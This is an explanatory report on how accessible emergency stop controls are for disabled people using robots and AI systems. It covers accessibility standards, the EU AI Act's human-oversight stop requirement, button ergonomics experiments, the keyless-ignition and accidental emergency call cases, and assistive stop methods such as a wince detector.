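These rules come from building design, and their exemptions make less sense in an emergency. They apply to fixed elements, not loose objects such as fire extinguishers, so they probably don't cover a handheld remote or a robot that moves around the room. Parts that only service or maintenance staff use are also exempt. If two controls serve the same element, only one has to comply. This works well for a cooker hood, where a second switch can be lower down. But if a robot has two stop buttons, the one closest to a wheelchair user when something goes wrong may be the one they can't reach.

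### Screens, apps and devices

EN 301 549 is the European standard for the accessibility of information and communication technology. For screens and apps, it relies on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *WCAG2ICT* (2025) gives guidance on applying WCAG to software and devices other than websites, including most robots and voice agents.

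The European standard on digital accessibility is moving to a new version. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that version 4.1.1 came out on 2 September 2026 and uses WCAG 2.2 at level AA, the middle of three levels. The authority expects the European Commission to cite the new version in the EU's Official Journal on 16 December 2026. Until then, version 3.2.1 from 2021, which uses the older WCAG 2.1, remains in force. The European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* explains that the Commission must first check the new version against the EU's two accessibility laws. Once the Commission cites it, a product that meets the new version counts as complying with those laws.

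The 2021 edition also has rules for hardware. If a control needs grasping, pinching or twisting, the product must offer another way to do the same thing. People must also be able to find the controls and tell them apart without seeing them or setting them off. This second rule is important for stop buttons because a blind person exploring a panel by hand should not halt the robot just by finding the button.

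Three of the WCAG 2.2 criteria affect an on-screen stop button.

At level AA, WCAG 2.2 usually requires a target, such as a stop button, to measure at least 24 by 24 CSS pixels, the unit that web designers use for layout. That is about 6.4 mm across at the nominal 96 pixels to the inch. The strictest level, AAA, requires 44 pixels, or about 11.6 mm. WCAG 2.1 had no minimum at level AA, so the new edition of EN 301 549 will introduce one. But 6.4 mm is far too small for someone who is frightened or steering a pointer with their head. The feeding robot whose stop button fills the browser window is a much better model.

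Accessibility guidelines usually require software that sets a time limit to let users turn it off, adjust it or extend it. This can keep an app from logging the user out and hiding the stop button, but it doesn't help when a robot arm is approaching, because the guidelines exempt real-time events and changing a time limit can't delay contact. If a user needs five seconds to act, the robot must move slowly enough to allow that time.

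The third criterion, pointer cancellation, causes a direct conflict with emergency use.

### When a stop should act on touch

Many people touch the wrong part of a screen, especially people with a tremor. WCAG therefore normally requires an app to wait until the finger lifts before acting, so the user can cancel by sliding the finger off the target before lifting it. An app may act as soon as the finger lands if lifting the finger reverses the effect.

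Neither arrangement suits an emergency stop. If the machine waits for the finger to lift, the delay depends on how long the user presses. An arm moving at 25 cm per second travels 2.5 cm during a tap of a tenth of a second. A frightened person may press hard and hold on, as drivers do when they mistake the accelerator for the brake, and a two-second hold would let the arm travel 50 cm before the stop command registered. If the person's hand shakes and slides off the button, the app treats this as a cancellation and the arm keeps moving. The other arrangement is worse, because the robot would start moving again as soon as the user let go.

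WCAG makes an exception where acting on touch is "essential", meaning that removing this behaviour would fundamentally change what the control does and that no other method within the rules could achieve the same result. An on-screen piano clearly qualifies because its notes have to sound when the finger lands.

The exception does not mention emergency stops, but it should apply to a stop control for a robot near a person. Stopping the robot only when the user's finger lifts adds an unpredictable delay, which defeats the control's main purpose, and neither of the permitted arrangements fixes this. The designer should record this reason for using the exception. It would be harder to justify for a voice agent reading out the weather, where waiting for the finger to lift does no harm.

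The restart button should act on release, because an accidental restart can injure someone and the user has time to cancel it. Stopping on touch will cause more accidental stops among people with a tremor, so the stop should also be gentle and easy to undo.

On a phone with a screen reader switched on, which speaks the contents of the screen to blind users, the first touch usually reads out a button's name and a double tap activates it. A stop button that should act on touch may therefore need three taps. A physical button avoids both this problem and the pointer rule.

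### Height, reset and colour

The conflict over height is the easiest to solve. A button at 160 cm is within the range for machines but 38 cm above the ADA limit, and some wheelchair users cannot reach it. The two ranges overlap between 60 and 122 cm, so a button at 100 cm satisfies both. The top of the shared range falls to 112 cm for a forward reach over a deep counter, and to 91 cm if the users include children as young as three.

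Even this lower range assumes that the user is sitting or standing. Someone who has fallen, or whom a robot has knocked over, may be unable to reach a control 60 cm above the floor. ISO 13850 also allows wires or ropes as actuators, which can hang lower than a button can be mounted.

Resetting the button is harder to reconcile with accessibility rules. Control Design describes twisting or pulling the button as the usual method, and both are difficult for someone with arthritis or a weak grip. The ADA rules prohibit operable parts that require tight grasping or twisting of the wrist. The machine-safety rules require only that the reset is deliberate, a point IDEC, a switch manufacturer, also emphasises. The Machinery Regulation refers to "an appropriate operation". A designer could therefore use a lever that users push with the side of the hand to release the latch.

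One reason to leave the reset to a carer is that the carer can first check whether anyone is hurt. The drawback is that a person alone at home who can press the stop button but can't release it may be stuck behind a motionless robot for hours.

Blind users can't identify an emergency stop button by its required red and yellow colouring, and ISO 13850's ban on text and symbols seems to rule out braille on the button. Corada, by contrast, describes lift panels with the emergency buttons grouped at the bottom, at least 35 inches (89 cm) above the floor, and marked with tactile symbols and braille. For the emergency stop, WBDG's *Elevator controls* specifies the word "stop" in three braille cells. An older design in the University of Oregon's *Figure 23a* uses a raised octagon, the shape of a road stop sign.

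The lift industry has since moved away from passenger stop buttons, and Corada notes that the American lift code no longer permits them inside the car. Their markings could still be useful on a robot. A designer can put the octagon and braille beside the yellow background, where they break neither rule, and give the button a shape unlike any other control on the machine. The layout also has to be the same each time so that nobody has to search for the braille in an emergency.

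### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. An ordinary voice assistant that sets timers and places orders is usually in neither group.

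The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. They must also be able to override its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Robinette and colleagues studied this tendency in a mock fire, where people followed a faulty robot, but awareness alone may not be enough to overcome it.

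The words "similar procedure" could include speech, a switch or a gesture, so Article 14 is more flexible than the definition of an emergency stop device. Requiring a "safe state" is also better than requiring the power to be cut, especially for a walking robot. But Article 14 covers only people with an oversight role, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". It gives a patient next to a robot no right to a stop control, even if the overseer is in another room.

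Point (l) of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* separately requires providers of high-risk systems to meet the accessibility requirements in two directives, one covering public-sector websites and apps and the other, the European Accessibility Act, covering certain products and services. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act* says the duty applies where a system already falls within those laws, for example as part of a self-service terminal or an online bank. On that reading, point (l) would not require a warehouse robot's control screen to be accessible, even if the person overseeing the robot is blind.

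Neither provision specifies how large a stop control should be, how much force it may take or how quickly the system must respond. Neither requires testing with disabled users or a second way to stop the system for people who cannot use the first. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reports that European and international bodies were still developing standards for checking human oversight.

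### When the AI Act's duties apply

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A provider that puts a model of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

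Under the same law, most of the AI Act's duties will no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine, such as a robot. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, so the duty to provide a way to stop the system should carry over.

The accessibility duty may not apply to robots whose AI performs a safety function, because Article 16 is not among the articles that the Omnibus requires the Commission to reflect. Unless the Commission chooses to go further, these robots will need a way for their overseers to stop them, but the AI rules will not require it to be accessible. The European Accessibility Act will still apply to any product it already covers, and the Machinery Regulation's ergonomic rules will still apply to operators.

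EUROGIP, a French body concerned with workplace accidents, notes that no harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation deal with AI yet. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act once those exist. Driverless road vehicles have separate approval rules.

### Requirements and gaps by user group

| User group | Requirement | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | Controls 38 to 122 cm above the floor | U.S. Access Board | Machine buttons may be as high as 1.7 m, and the ADA range probably doesn't cover mobile robots or remotes |
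| People with weak or stiff hands | One hand, no tight grasp, pinch or twist, at most 22.2 N | WBDG | Many emergency stops need a twist or pull to reset |
| People who cannot use their hands | A single human action starts the stop | ISO | The emergency stop device must be manually actuated |
| Blind people | Tactile symbols and braille on lift buttons | Corada | Emergency stops on machines rely on colour, with no text or symbol on the button |
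| Deaf people | A sound or light signal for dangerous faults | European Union, Machinery Regulation | A sound alone may satisfy the wording |
| People with a tremor | A chance to cancel a touch on a screen | WCAG 2.2 | The "essential" exception doesn't mention emergency stops |
| Disabled people overseeing high-risk AI | A "stop" button or similar procedure | European Commission | No size, force or response time, and the accessibility duty may not apply |

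## Choosing the button: size, position, force and guards against accidental use

Standards specify the colour of an emergency stop button and the range of heights for it, but designers still have to choose its size and exact position and decide how to prevent accidental presses. Two experiments from the 1980s compared stop buttons directly. Most other evidence comes from exit doors, car ignitions and phones.

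### Two experiments on stop buttons

An ergonomics experiment from 1986 compared several emergency stop button arrangements common on machinery. On average, people pressed an unguarded button faster than a guarded one and made fewer failed attempts. A mushroom-shaped button 3 inches (7.6 cm) across did better than an unguarded 7/8-inch (2.2 cm) button. Under adverse conditions, redesigning the surface of the mushroom head significantly reduced failed attempts.

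These results are good evidence against guards because they cover failed attempts as well as speed. But the mushroom button differed from the small one in both size and shape, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Ranking buttons doesn't show whether a particular person can use any of them. People in an experiment also expect to press a button, unlike a frightened person at home.

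*Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989; not the Collins who measured car pedals) examined size and position in more detail. A teach pendant is a hand-held control for programming an industrial robot. The participants were twelve men aged 21 to 30 who had never worked in robot programming or maintenance. Each held a simulated pendant and kept three fingers on a touch pad while watching a robot repeat a task. When the arm moved erratically, he had to let go of the pad and press the stop button.

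The button was either half an inch (1.3 cm) or one inch (2.5 cm) across, and Collins tried it in ten positions. Each man practised 20 stops and then made 60 measured ones. Averaged over the positions on each side of the pendant, the times from letting go of the pad to pressing the button were:

| Side of the pendant | Half-inch button | One-inch button |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 167 ms | 153 ms |
| Top | 166 ms | 160 ms |
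| Right | 146 ms | 140 ms |
| Front | 128 ms | 115 ms |

The front was fastest, probably because the hand could reach it without changing direction, as it had to for the other sides. The larger button was faster in all ten positions, by 2 to 17 milliseconds. Collins recommended putting the stop button on the same surface as the other keys and making it more than half an inch across.

The differences were small for these men. The slowest combination took 59 milliseconds longer than the fastest, and an arm moving at 25 cm per second travels about 1.5 cm in that time. The measured times also excluded the time needed to notice the fault and decide to act. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* describes a Japanese experiment that included both. People pressed a pendant button that should have made a robot rise, but the robot moved towards them instead. They took 0.53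 seconds on average to press stop. A designer allowing for responses two standard deviations slower than average would have to assume 1.42 seconds.

Collins's results may not hold for disabled or frightened users. All twelve men chose to hold the pendant in the left hand and press with the right, which a person with one working arm can't do. For that person, a button on the side, under the thumb of the holding hand, might be quicker than one on the front. The men also stood behind a barrier, and the experimenters had told them that the robot often malfunctioned, so they were neither in danger nor taken by surprise.

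The experiment measured time but not mistakes, so it does not show whether putting the button among the other keys makes people more likely to press the wrong one. An early Swedish investigation of 15 robot accidents found that pressing the wrong control was a common cause. A stop button on the front of a pendant therefore needs empty space around it.

### Size and distance

*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* estimates the time to reach a stop button with Fitts's law, a formula for aimed movements:

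movement time = k × log₂(distance to the button ÷ size of the button + 0.5)

The constant k is about 70 to 120 milliseconds. Only the ratio of distance to diameter matters, so halving the distance helps as much as doubling the diameter.

With k at 100 milliseconds, reaching a button 30 cm away takes about 0.38 seconds if it is 2.2 cm wide and 0.22 seconds if it is 7.6 cm wide. Moving the small button to within 10 cm of the hand reduces the time almost as much, to 0.23 seconds, which helps where a large button won't fit, such as on a wheelchair armrest.

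Button size and distance should matter more to people who move slowly. If a motor impairment made k five times as large, the 7.6 cm button would save about 0.83 seconds, during which a robot arm moving at 25 cm per second travels 21 cm. The factor of five is illustrative, and a designer would have to measure the real value for each user.

The formula does not fit Collins's results well. For a movement of 10 cm, it predicts that enlarging the button from half an inch to one inch makes the movement at least 60 milliseconds faster, but the men were at most 17 milliseconds faster. They may not have needed to aim precisely at a raised button after so much practice. The formula also assumes that the hand reaches the target, so it can't predict how often someone will miss. It can help a designer compare layouts on paper, but the final choice should be based on trials with the users.

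### Exit doors for crowds and for staff

Two European standards for exit doors set different requirements for emergency controls, depending on what users can be expected to know. EN 1125 covers doors where a crowd may panic and people may not know how the door works. It requires a horizontal bar across the door that releases the latch when pushed. EN 179 covers exits for people who know the building, such as its staff, and allows a lever handle or a push pad.

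To use a lever, a person has to find it and press it down before pushing the door. Someone at the front of a crowd may not have room to do this, and may not see the lever.

The designer of a stop control can also start by asking who will need it. A technician who uses a pendant every day is like the staff in EN 179 and can learn a particular grip or sequence. A guest in a house with a robot, an agency carer on a first visit and a passenger new to driverless taxis are more like the crowd in EN 1125. If both groups may need the same control, it should suit people who have never seen it before.

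Exit doors are easier to design than stop controls in one respect, because opening one by mistake usually does little harm. People can use a push bar without learning how, but they still need the strength and reach to push it.

### Switches that stop the robot when a hand lets go or clenches

A three-position enabling switch reverses the usual arrangement. Instead of pressing something to stop the robot, the operator has to keep holding the switch for the robot to be able to move. It works as follows:

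1. With no pressure on the switch, the robot cannot move.
2. A light squeeze brings the switch to its middle position and allows movement, though a separate control starts it.
3. Letting go stops the robot.
4. Squeezing harder, past the middle position, also stops it.
5. When the hand relaxes after a hard squeeze, the switch returns to its resting position without allowing movement on the way.

The last step prevents the robot from starting again when a frightened operator recovers and loosens their grip.

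The hard-squeeze position is there because a person in an emergency may either let go of an object or hold on tighter. Tests have shown both reactions, according to a note from the American robot safety standard reproduced in ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches*. Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues, in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*, compare this design with a two-position switch, which allows movement for as long as someone squeezes it, so the robot keeps moving towards the operator if their hand clenches in fright.

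Programming a robot can take a whole day, so the switch's middle position has to be light enough to hold for hours. But the hard squeeze that stops the robot has to take much more force, or the robot will stop whenever the operator's grip tightens a little. Miyauchi and colleagues built one switch that needs about 3 newtons to hold in the middle position and 15 to squeeze past it, and another that needs 3 and 25. With both, the grip can loosen by about 1 mm before the switch turns off.

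Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues compare three grips in *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety*, a later paper from the same company, the switch maker IDEC. The original grip takes about 12 newtons to hold and 46 to squeeze past the holding position. The team made a lighter version, at 4 and 30 newtons, and a slimmer one, at 3 and 27, because women's grip strength in Japan is on average about 17 kg lower than men's and their hands are about 10 mm shorter.

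Kamatani and colleagues asked 42 people of various ages to rank the three switches. People with longer hands more often thought the stiffest switch had the right force for the hard squeeze, and people with shorter hands tended to choose the slimmest. The researchers suggest that people with long hands, who often have a strong grip, might accidentally squeeze past the middle position of a switch that takes little force. No single switch suited everyone, even among people with no stated impairment. The survey recorded preferences and did not test how people squeeze the switches when startled.

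None of this research tested disabled users, but the forces suggest who would have trouble:

- **People who cannot grip.** The robot will not move at all for them. This is safe, but it makes the robot useless unless someone else holds the switch.
- **People with a weak grip.** They may manage 3 newtons but not 27, so letting go is the only way they can stop the robot. All three of IDEC's grips need more than the 22.2 newtons that the American accessibility rules allow for ordinary controls.
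- **People with a tremor.** Their grip may stray out of the middle position again and again, which causes false activations.
- **People with spasticity, in which muscles tighten involuntarily.** A strong spasm stops the robot whether or not there is any danger. A weaker one is worse, because a hand that can neither open nor squeeze past the middle position keeps the robot running.

A person who freezes may have the same problem as someone with a weak spasm. If their grip doesn't change, the switch stays in the middle position and the robot carries on. An enabling switch therefore stops the robot when a frightened person lets go or squeezes hard, but not when they freeze. Kamatani and colleagues also offer an emergency stop button on the grip so that a person can stop the robot on purpose, because the enabling switch relies on an unconscious reaction.

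### Holding the ignition button for three seconds

On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, a 19-year veteran of the California Highway Patrol, was driving a loaned Lexus near San Diego when it sped out of control and crashed, killing all four people in it. The wrong kind of floor mat had apparently trapped the accelerator, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011).

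The car had a start/stop button instead of a key. Pressing the button stopped the engine immediately if the car was stationary, but if the car was moving, the driver had to hold the button for up to three seconds. The dashboard did not explain this. No one in the car survived, so no one could say whether Saylor had tried the button, but the investigator listed it among the significant factors in the crash.

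In July 2007 a Toyota Camry in California accelerated unexpectedly. Its driver pressed the power button several times, not knowing that he needed to hold it down. The car hit a Honda Accord and killed the other driver.

Carmakers had added the delay so that a driver who knocked the button at speed would not shut off the engine and lose power assistance for steering and braking. But NASA engineers, who examined the Toyota cases for NHTSA, pointed out that people in an emergency fall back on what they have practised. Drivers turn off a parked car's engine with a brief push every day, but in a moving car a brief push failed however often they repeated it. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 83 m in three seconds.

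In 2011 NHTSA proposed that, whether a car was moving or parked, the driver would hold the button for half a second to stop the engine, which would have to stop within a second of the first push. NHTSA hoped that a half-second hold would be long enough to prevent most accidental stops and short enough for drivers to accept in everyday use. It also suggested that a better position could keep the button away from a driver's wrist or bracelet.

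The case for using the same action every time is stronger than the case for setting the time at half a second. NHTSA took that figure from voluntary industry guidance, which gave a range of 0.5 to 2 seconds. The experts who wrote the guidance relied on their experience and on some company studies whose data they did not share. NHTSA relied largely on drivers' complaints, and acknowledged that nobody had followed up most of them.

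The industry guidance also said that two or three presses in a row should stop a moving car. NHTSA left this out, reasoning that drivers used to a half-second hold would have no reason to press repeatedly. That may be true of people in their own cars, but Saylor was driving a loaned one. Accepting either a hold or repeated presses would have been safer.

NHTSA also considered requiring a separate red switch in plain view, like the one American rules require on the right handlebar of a motorcycle. Ideally drivers would use it whenever they turned off the vehicle, so they would know it well in an emergency. NHTSA decided against it because of the cost, and because it couldn't tell whether drivers would find the switch easier than a standardised start/stop button.

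Carmakers opposed NHTSA's 2011 proposal and accused the agency of doing too little research, according to The Safety Record's *Congress Forces NHTSA to Address Keyless Safety Hazards*. By 2019, 91% of new vehicles had push-button ignition as standard equipment. eCFR's *Standard No. 114; Theft protection and rollaway prevention* still contained no rule on hold times in August 2026.

### Accidental emergency calls

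With car ignitions, the protection against accidental use blocked people who really needed to stop. Smartphones had the opposite problem, as their protections failed to prevent accidental emergency calls. According to Devon and Cornwall Police, an update to Android phones between October 2022 and February 2023 added a function that calls the emergency services when someone presses the power button five or more times. Besides requiring repeated presses, the function protects against accidental calls with a countdown during which the owner can cancel, according to Cuthbertson (2023) in *Android update blamed for record number of 999 calls*.

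Accidental calls still rose sharply. An Oregon official linked the latest part of the rise there to the Android feature, according to Foden-Vencil's *Oregon’s 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (2023). One British police force received 169 silent calls in 19 hours on one Sunday, according to the BBC's *Police warn Android phone users over 999 call feature*. Strathcona County's *Increase in non-emergency calls to 9-1-1* (2023) reports that almost 26% of the Canadian county's emergency calls in the first five months of 2023 were accidental, but that figure includes pocket dials, hang-ups and wrong numbers.

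The European Emergency Number Association's *The False Call Mystery* (2023) puts the number of silent calls worldwide in the millions, but according to an editor's note from September 2023, the problem had largely been resolved by then.

These figures count calls, so they don't give the rate of accidental calls per phone, which may have been very low given how many people carry one. But they show that requiring five presses is not enough by itself to prevent accidental calls. Whatever presses the button once in a pocket or bag can easily press it again, and the countdown doesn't help if the owner doesn't notice it.

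Repeated presses of a button on a dashboard probably come from a driver in trouble, but in a pocket they may come from a bunch of keys. A designer therefore needs to know what sets the button off by accident before choosing how to protect it.

As with the phone calls, a false activation may also make work for other people. Devon and Cornwall Police never ignore a silent call, and staff spend time ringing back to check whether the caller needs help. A robot that calls a carer or a control room whenever someone presses stop could create the same burden.

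### Guards, holds, double actions and confirmations

A guard blocks knocks from the side, but it can also block a hand that comes in at the wrong angle. Collars are common on construction and mobile machinery, where they also keep debris away from the button. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014) calls a full collar "in principle not acceptable" under the older Machinery Directive, unless testing shows it is suitable. A fist or the side of a hand may not fit inside a collar, so the tests should include people who press that way.

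The same document rejects the flap stop, a hinged cover with a red button on it that presses the real stop button underneath. If someone leaves the flap open, the red button no longer works. A person with one weak hand may be unable to lift a transparent cover and press the button under it in the same movement.

Requiring a long hold keeps brief knocks from triggering a stop, but it also delays every real stop. The delay is even longer for a person with a tremor who loses contact with the button and has to start again.

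Requiring two actions, such as twisting and then pressing or pressing two buttons at once, makes accidental use less likely if a single knock can't produce both. Some industry advice for driverless taxis recommends a stop control that takes two motions. But the user has to know both actions and be able to perform them, and stress makes people leave out steps.

Asking for confirmation is the worst way to prevent accidental stops, because the machine keeps moving until the user answers. It should stop first and then ask whether to continue, so that it stays stopped if the user can't answer.

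Some ways of preventing accidental presses don't make it harder to stop the machine on purpose. A designer can move the button out of the path of elbows and bags, or put a ridge on the side where knocks come from. Requiring more force is less promising, because it blocks weak deliberate presses as well as knocks, and neither of the 1980s experiments shows how much force is best. Collins deliberately kept the force the same for every button.

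### A worked example

Suppose a company runs a million rides in vehicles with a stop button, and passengers need the button and try to use it on ten of those rides. The company is considering adding a guard against accidental presses. All the rates here are assumptions chosen to show the method.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| False activations | 500 | 50 |
| Share of real attempts that fail | 5% | 30% |
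| Missed activations in ten emergencies | 0.5 | 3 |

The guard prevents 450 false activations, 90% of the total, but it also adds 2.5 missed emergencies, which a report on false activations alone would leave out. That is 180 false activations prevented for each additional missed emergency, so the guard is worthwhile only if one missed emergency is less bad than 180 false activations. It is not worthwhile if a false activation means a two-minute delay and a missed emergency could mean a death.

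The answer depends heavily on how common emergencies are. If there were 100 emergencies in a million rides instead of ten, the guard would add 25 missed activations, and the break-even point would fall to 18 false activations for each missed activation. With only one emergency, it would rise to 1,800. A company probably knows its number of false activations far better than its number of emergencies, so it should repeat the calculation with several estimates of the number of emergencies.

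The 30% is an average, so it can hide who is affected. The guard might make the button somewhat harder for everyone to use. But the average would also be about 30% if a quarter of passengers couldn't open the guard at all, leaving them without a usable stop button, and about 7% of the others' attempts failed. The company needs to record missed activations separately for people with different impairments.

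False activations can also injure people. A vehicle that brakes hard in fast traffic may cause a crash, and a robot that goes limp may drop what it is carrying. In these cases the designer should first change what the machine does when someone presses the button.

### Making a false stop less costly

In the example, the guard cut false activations by 90%. Cutting the cost of each one by 90% instead would reduce the total cost by the same amount, without causing any extra missed emergencies. The company could do this by making it easy to resume after a stop or by having the machine respond in stages.

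Resuming might take one deliberate press on a separate control once the user is ready. A feeding robot could hold the spoon still, then continue from the same point in the meal without repeating its setup. The 1987 model of reaction times gives another reason to make resuming easy. It treats pressing the stop button as a decision under uncertainty, in which a high penalty for restarting leads operators to wait for stronger evidence of danger.

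A standard emergency stop has to latch, so the easy-to-use control would normally be a separate run-stop. Each must halt the movement immediately, because a frightened person will press whichever is closer.

With a graded response, the first press brings the machine to a gentle stop, and further pressing produces a stronger response. This suits frightened users, who tend to press harder and repeatedly without being taught to. But the first stage has to remove the immediate danger by itself, since some people will manage only one press. And if a robot arm falls when it loses power, repeated presses must not cut the power while someone is underneath.

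NHTSA considered two milder responses for runaway cars: shifting into neutral, and switching to a "limp home" mode that limits engine power. Either would have kept power assistance for steering and braking. NHTSA rejected both, partly because a driver who presses "off" and still hears the engine running may think the button has failed and do something dangerous. It also doubted whether limp-home mode would work, because the fault that opened the throttle might affect that mode too.

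Both objections apply to robots. A clear confirmation that the stop has worked matters even more if the arm stops but its motors keep humming. The gentle stop should also run on separate hardware from the program that moves the arm, so that a crash in that program could not disable the stop too.

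## Stopping a robot without reaching or pressing a standard button

People who cannot reach or press a standard button may already control a robot in another way, such as with a head tracker, a mouth-operated joystick or speech. A stop command can be added to the same system, but an arm that is shaving or feeding someone can get in the way of these controls just when the user needs to stop it. Grice and colleagues also point out that people with severe motor impairments have few ways to signal, and that operating the robot may take up all of them.

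The same problem arose in a home study in January 2025, when Jenamani, Silver and colleagues tested a feeding robot with two disabled people over six meals (*FEAST*, 2025). One participant moves an on-screen pointer with a reflective dot on his nose. He could not check the screen while a tool was at his mouth, and suggested putting a small display on the gripper.

His pointer also stopped working during one meal. Over the six meals, the researchers had to step in eight times because of web interface problems, seven of them caused by a network fault that blocked commands. The same fault could have blocked a stop command from that web page. A stop control therefore needs its own connection to the robot, and the user must be able to operate it with a movement they can still make during the task.

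### Why a scanning menu is too slow

Some people operate a computer through single-switch scanning, in which options light up in turn and the user presses a switch when the right one is lit. Suppose "stop" is one of ten options on a robot's menu, each lit for one second. A user who needs it at a random moment waits about 5 seconds on average for it to light up, and almost 10 seconds at worst. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 1.25 m in 5 seconds. If the user misses the one-second slot, they have to wait another full cycle.

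If the same person can press a separate stop switch in half a second, the arm travels only 12.5 cm. If the arm is 20 cm from the person and needs 5 cm to stop, its speed limit would be 1.5 cm per second with the worst-case wait of 10 seconds, compared with 30 cm per second with the separate switch.

Lighting up "stop" after each of the other options would cut the average wait for it to about 1 second, but choosing anything else would take almost twice as long.

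People with only one reliable movement can't operate two switches, but a single switch can choose from the menu while the robot is still and, with any press, stop the robot while it is moving. Grice and colleagues describe an early robotic workstation, built by Seamone and Schmeisser, in which the user's main control, a chin switch, also stopped any action with a single press. The on-screen button that fills the browser window in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* works on the same principle.

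After a stop, further presses must not restart the robot or select a menu option. The software could ignore the switch until the user has left it alone for a few seconds. The first option to light up should not be "continue".

One person in the FEAST study asked the robot to feed them as fast as it could. The software offered only low, medium and high speeds, which the researchers had set in advance. A designer could set the "high" speed for each user based on their measured activation time.

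### Switches, shouts and loud noises

Designers of assistive robots tried other kinds of stop control in the 1980s and 1990s. The table lists five that Grice and colleagues review. The weaknesses it gives are inferences from how each control works, not results of trials.

| Stop control | Robot | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Button that an occupational therapist positions for the user's foot, chin, elbow or shoulder | MASTER | Someone must move it when the user's posture or strength changes |
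| "Panic switch" near the cheek | DeVAR | The user may have to turn their head while a tool is against their face |
| Spoken "stop" | DeVAR | It is no use to someone who is mute or has a full mouth |
| Any loud noise | DeVAR | A dropped pan or a television can stop the robot |
| Chin switch | Seamone and Schmeisser's workstation | A broken switch removes both the stop and the main control |

The MASTER approach is the best starting point because the therapist finds out what the person can do before choosing where to put the button. The therapist should check the position with the robot arm in place, because a chin switch that works well at a desk may be useless when the arm is holding a razor to the person's jaw.

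Besides the three ways to stop in the table, DeVAR halted when it met an obstruction of more than about 2 kg. Stopping on loud noise may help someone who can cry out but cannot say a word clearly enough for a speech recogniser. If one method fails in 10% of emergencies and another in 20%, and the failures are independent, both fail in only 2%. Often the failures won't be independent. For example, a spoon in the mouth can prevent the user from both speaking and turning their head.

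Distance also helped keep users of these early robots safe. DeVAR could bring a spoon or razor to the user's face only at the limit of its reach. A robot on wheels can drive up to someone in a wheelchair or bed, so that person's safety depends more on the stop control.

Grice and colleagues also mention a robotic lawnmower whose owner has to press a large "STOP" button to reach the control panel, and so practises stopping the mower each time they change a setting. An assistive robot could likewise require the user to press their stop switch at the start of every session. This would also show whether the switch works and whether the user can still reach it.

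### Detecting a wince

Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, helped Grice and colleagues design the "wouse" (from "wince" and "mouse"), a run-stop triggered by wincing. People often wince when something hurts, and many people with quadriplegia can still wince deliberately.

The prototype uses the sensor from an optical computer mouse, fixed inside one arm of a pair of safety goggles. Instead of tracking movement over a desk, the sensor tracks the skin just behind the eye, which a wince pulls forward. Electrodes that read muscle or brain signals would typically need careful skin preparation, whereas the wouse goes on much like a pair of glasses.

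The software processes the movements as follows:

1. It ignores movements with a magnitude below 2.5 on the sensor's scale. Most of these come from slight facial movements or shifting goggles.
2. It keeps a record of the larger movements from the last 250 milliseconds. A longer period would be slightly more accurate but slower to respond.
3. It describes each new movement with five numbers: its size, its direction, and the count, total size and average direction of the movements in that period.
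4. A support vector machine, a program that learns from examples how to separate two classes, labels the movement as wincing or not wincing.
5. If the label is "wincing", the software halts the robot's motors and puts the robot in standby, just as the physical run-stop would.

The computer that reads the goggles also sends the robot a regular "heartbeat" signal to show the connection is working. If the signal is lost, the robot beeps and gives warnings but does not stop. Grice and colleagues note that it could stop instead. Stopping would be safer for someone who is mute and alone, because a warning that the stop control has failed doesn't give them another way to stop the robot. The heartbeat comes from the computer, so it may continue even if the goggles have slipped.

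In the first study, ten able-bodied people followed instructions to wince, nod, shake their heads or make one of six facial expressions. Each person did each action 30 times. The researchers trained the software on 29 examples of every action and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested every example.

Only three people produced enough skin movement for the software to work with. Five others produced very little, and two produced none that the sensor could detect. The results for the three were:

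| Participant | Winces recognised | Other actions mistaken for a wince |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7.7% |
| 9 | 29 of 30 (97%) | 12.3% |
| 10 | 30 of 30 (100%) | 5.0% |
| All three, with shared training data | 73 of 90 (81%) | 9.1% |

The software recognised 80 of the 90 winces when trained separately for each person, and 73 when trained on all three people together, so individual training seems worthwhile. But seven of the ten participants could not use the device, so even participant 10's perfect score is little evidence of how well it works overall.

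Looks of disgust and joy caused the most false activations, probably because both raise the cheeks, as wincing does. During a meal, a user might stop the robot by smiling at a joke or looking disgusted by the food.

The second study was the small trial in which four people scraped tape off their faces against a robot-held tool. The wouse never triggered falsely, even when they contorted their faces and bumped the goggles, but it missed two of their four deliberate winces.

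The software misclassified one of the two missed winces. In the other, the person's skin did not move enough to pass the threshold, although the researchers had adjusted the goggles beforehand.

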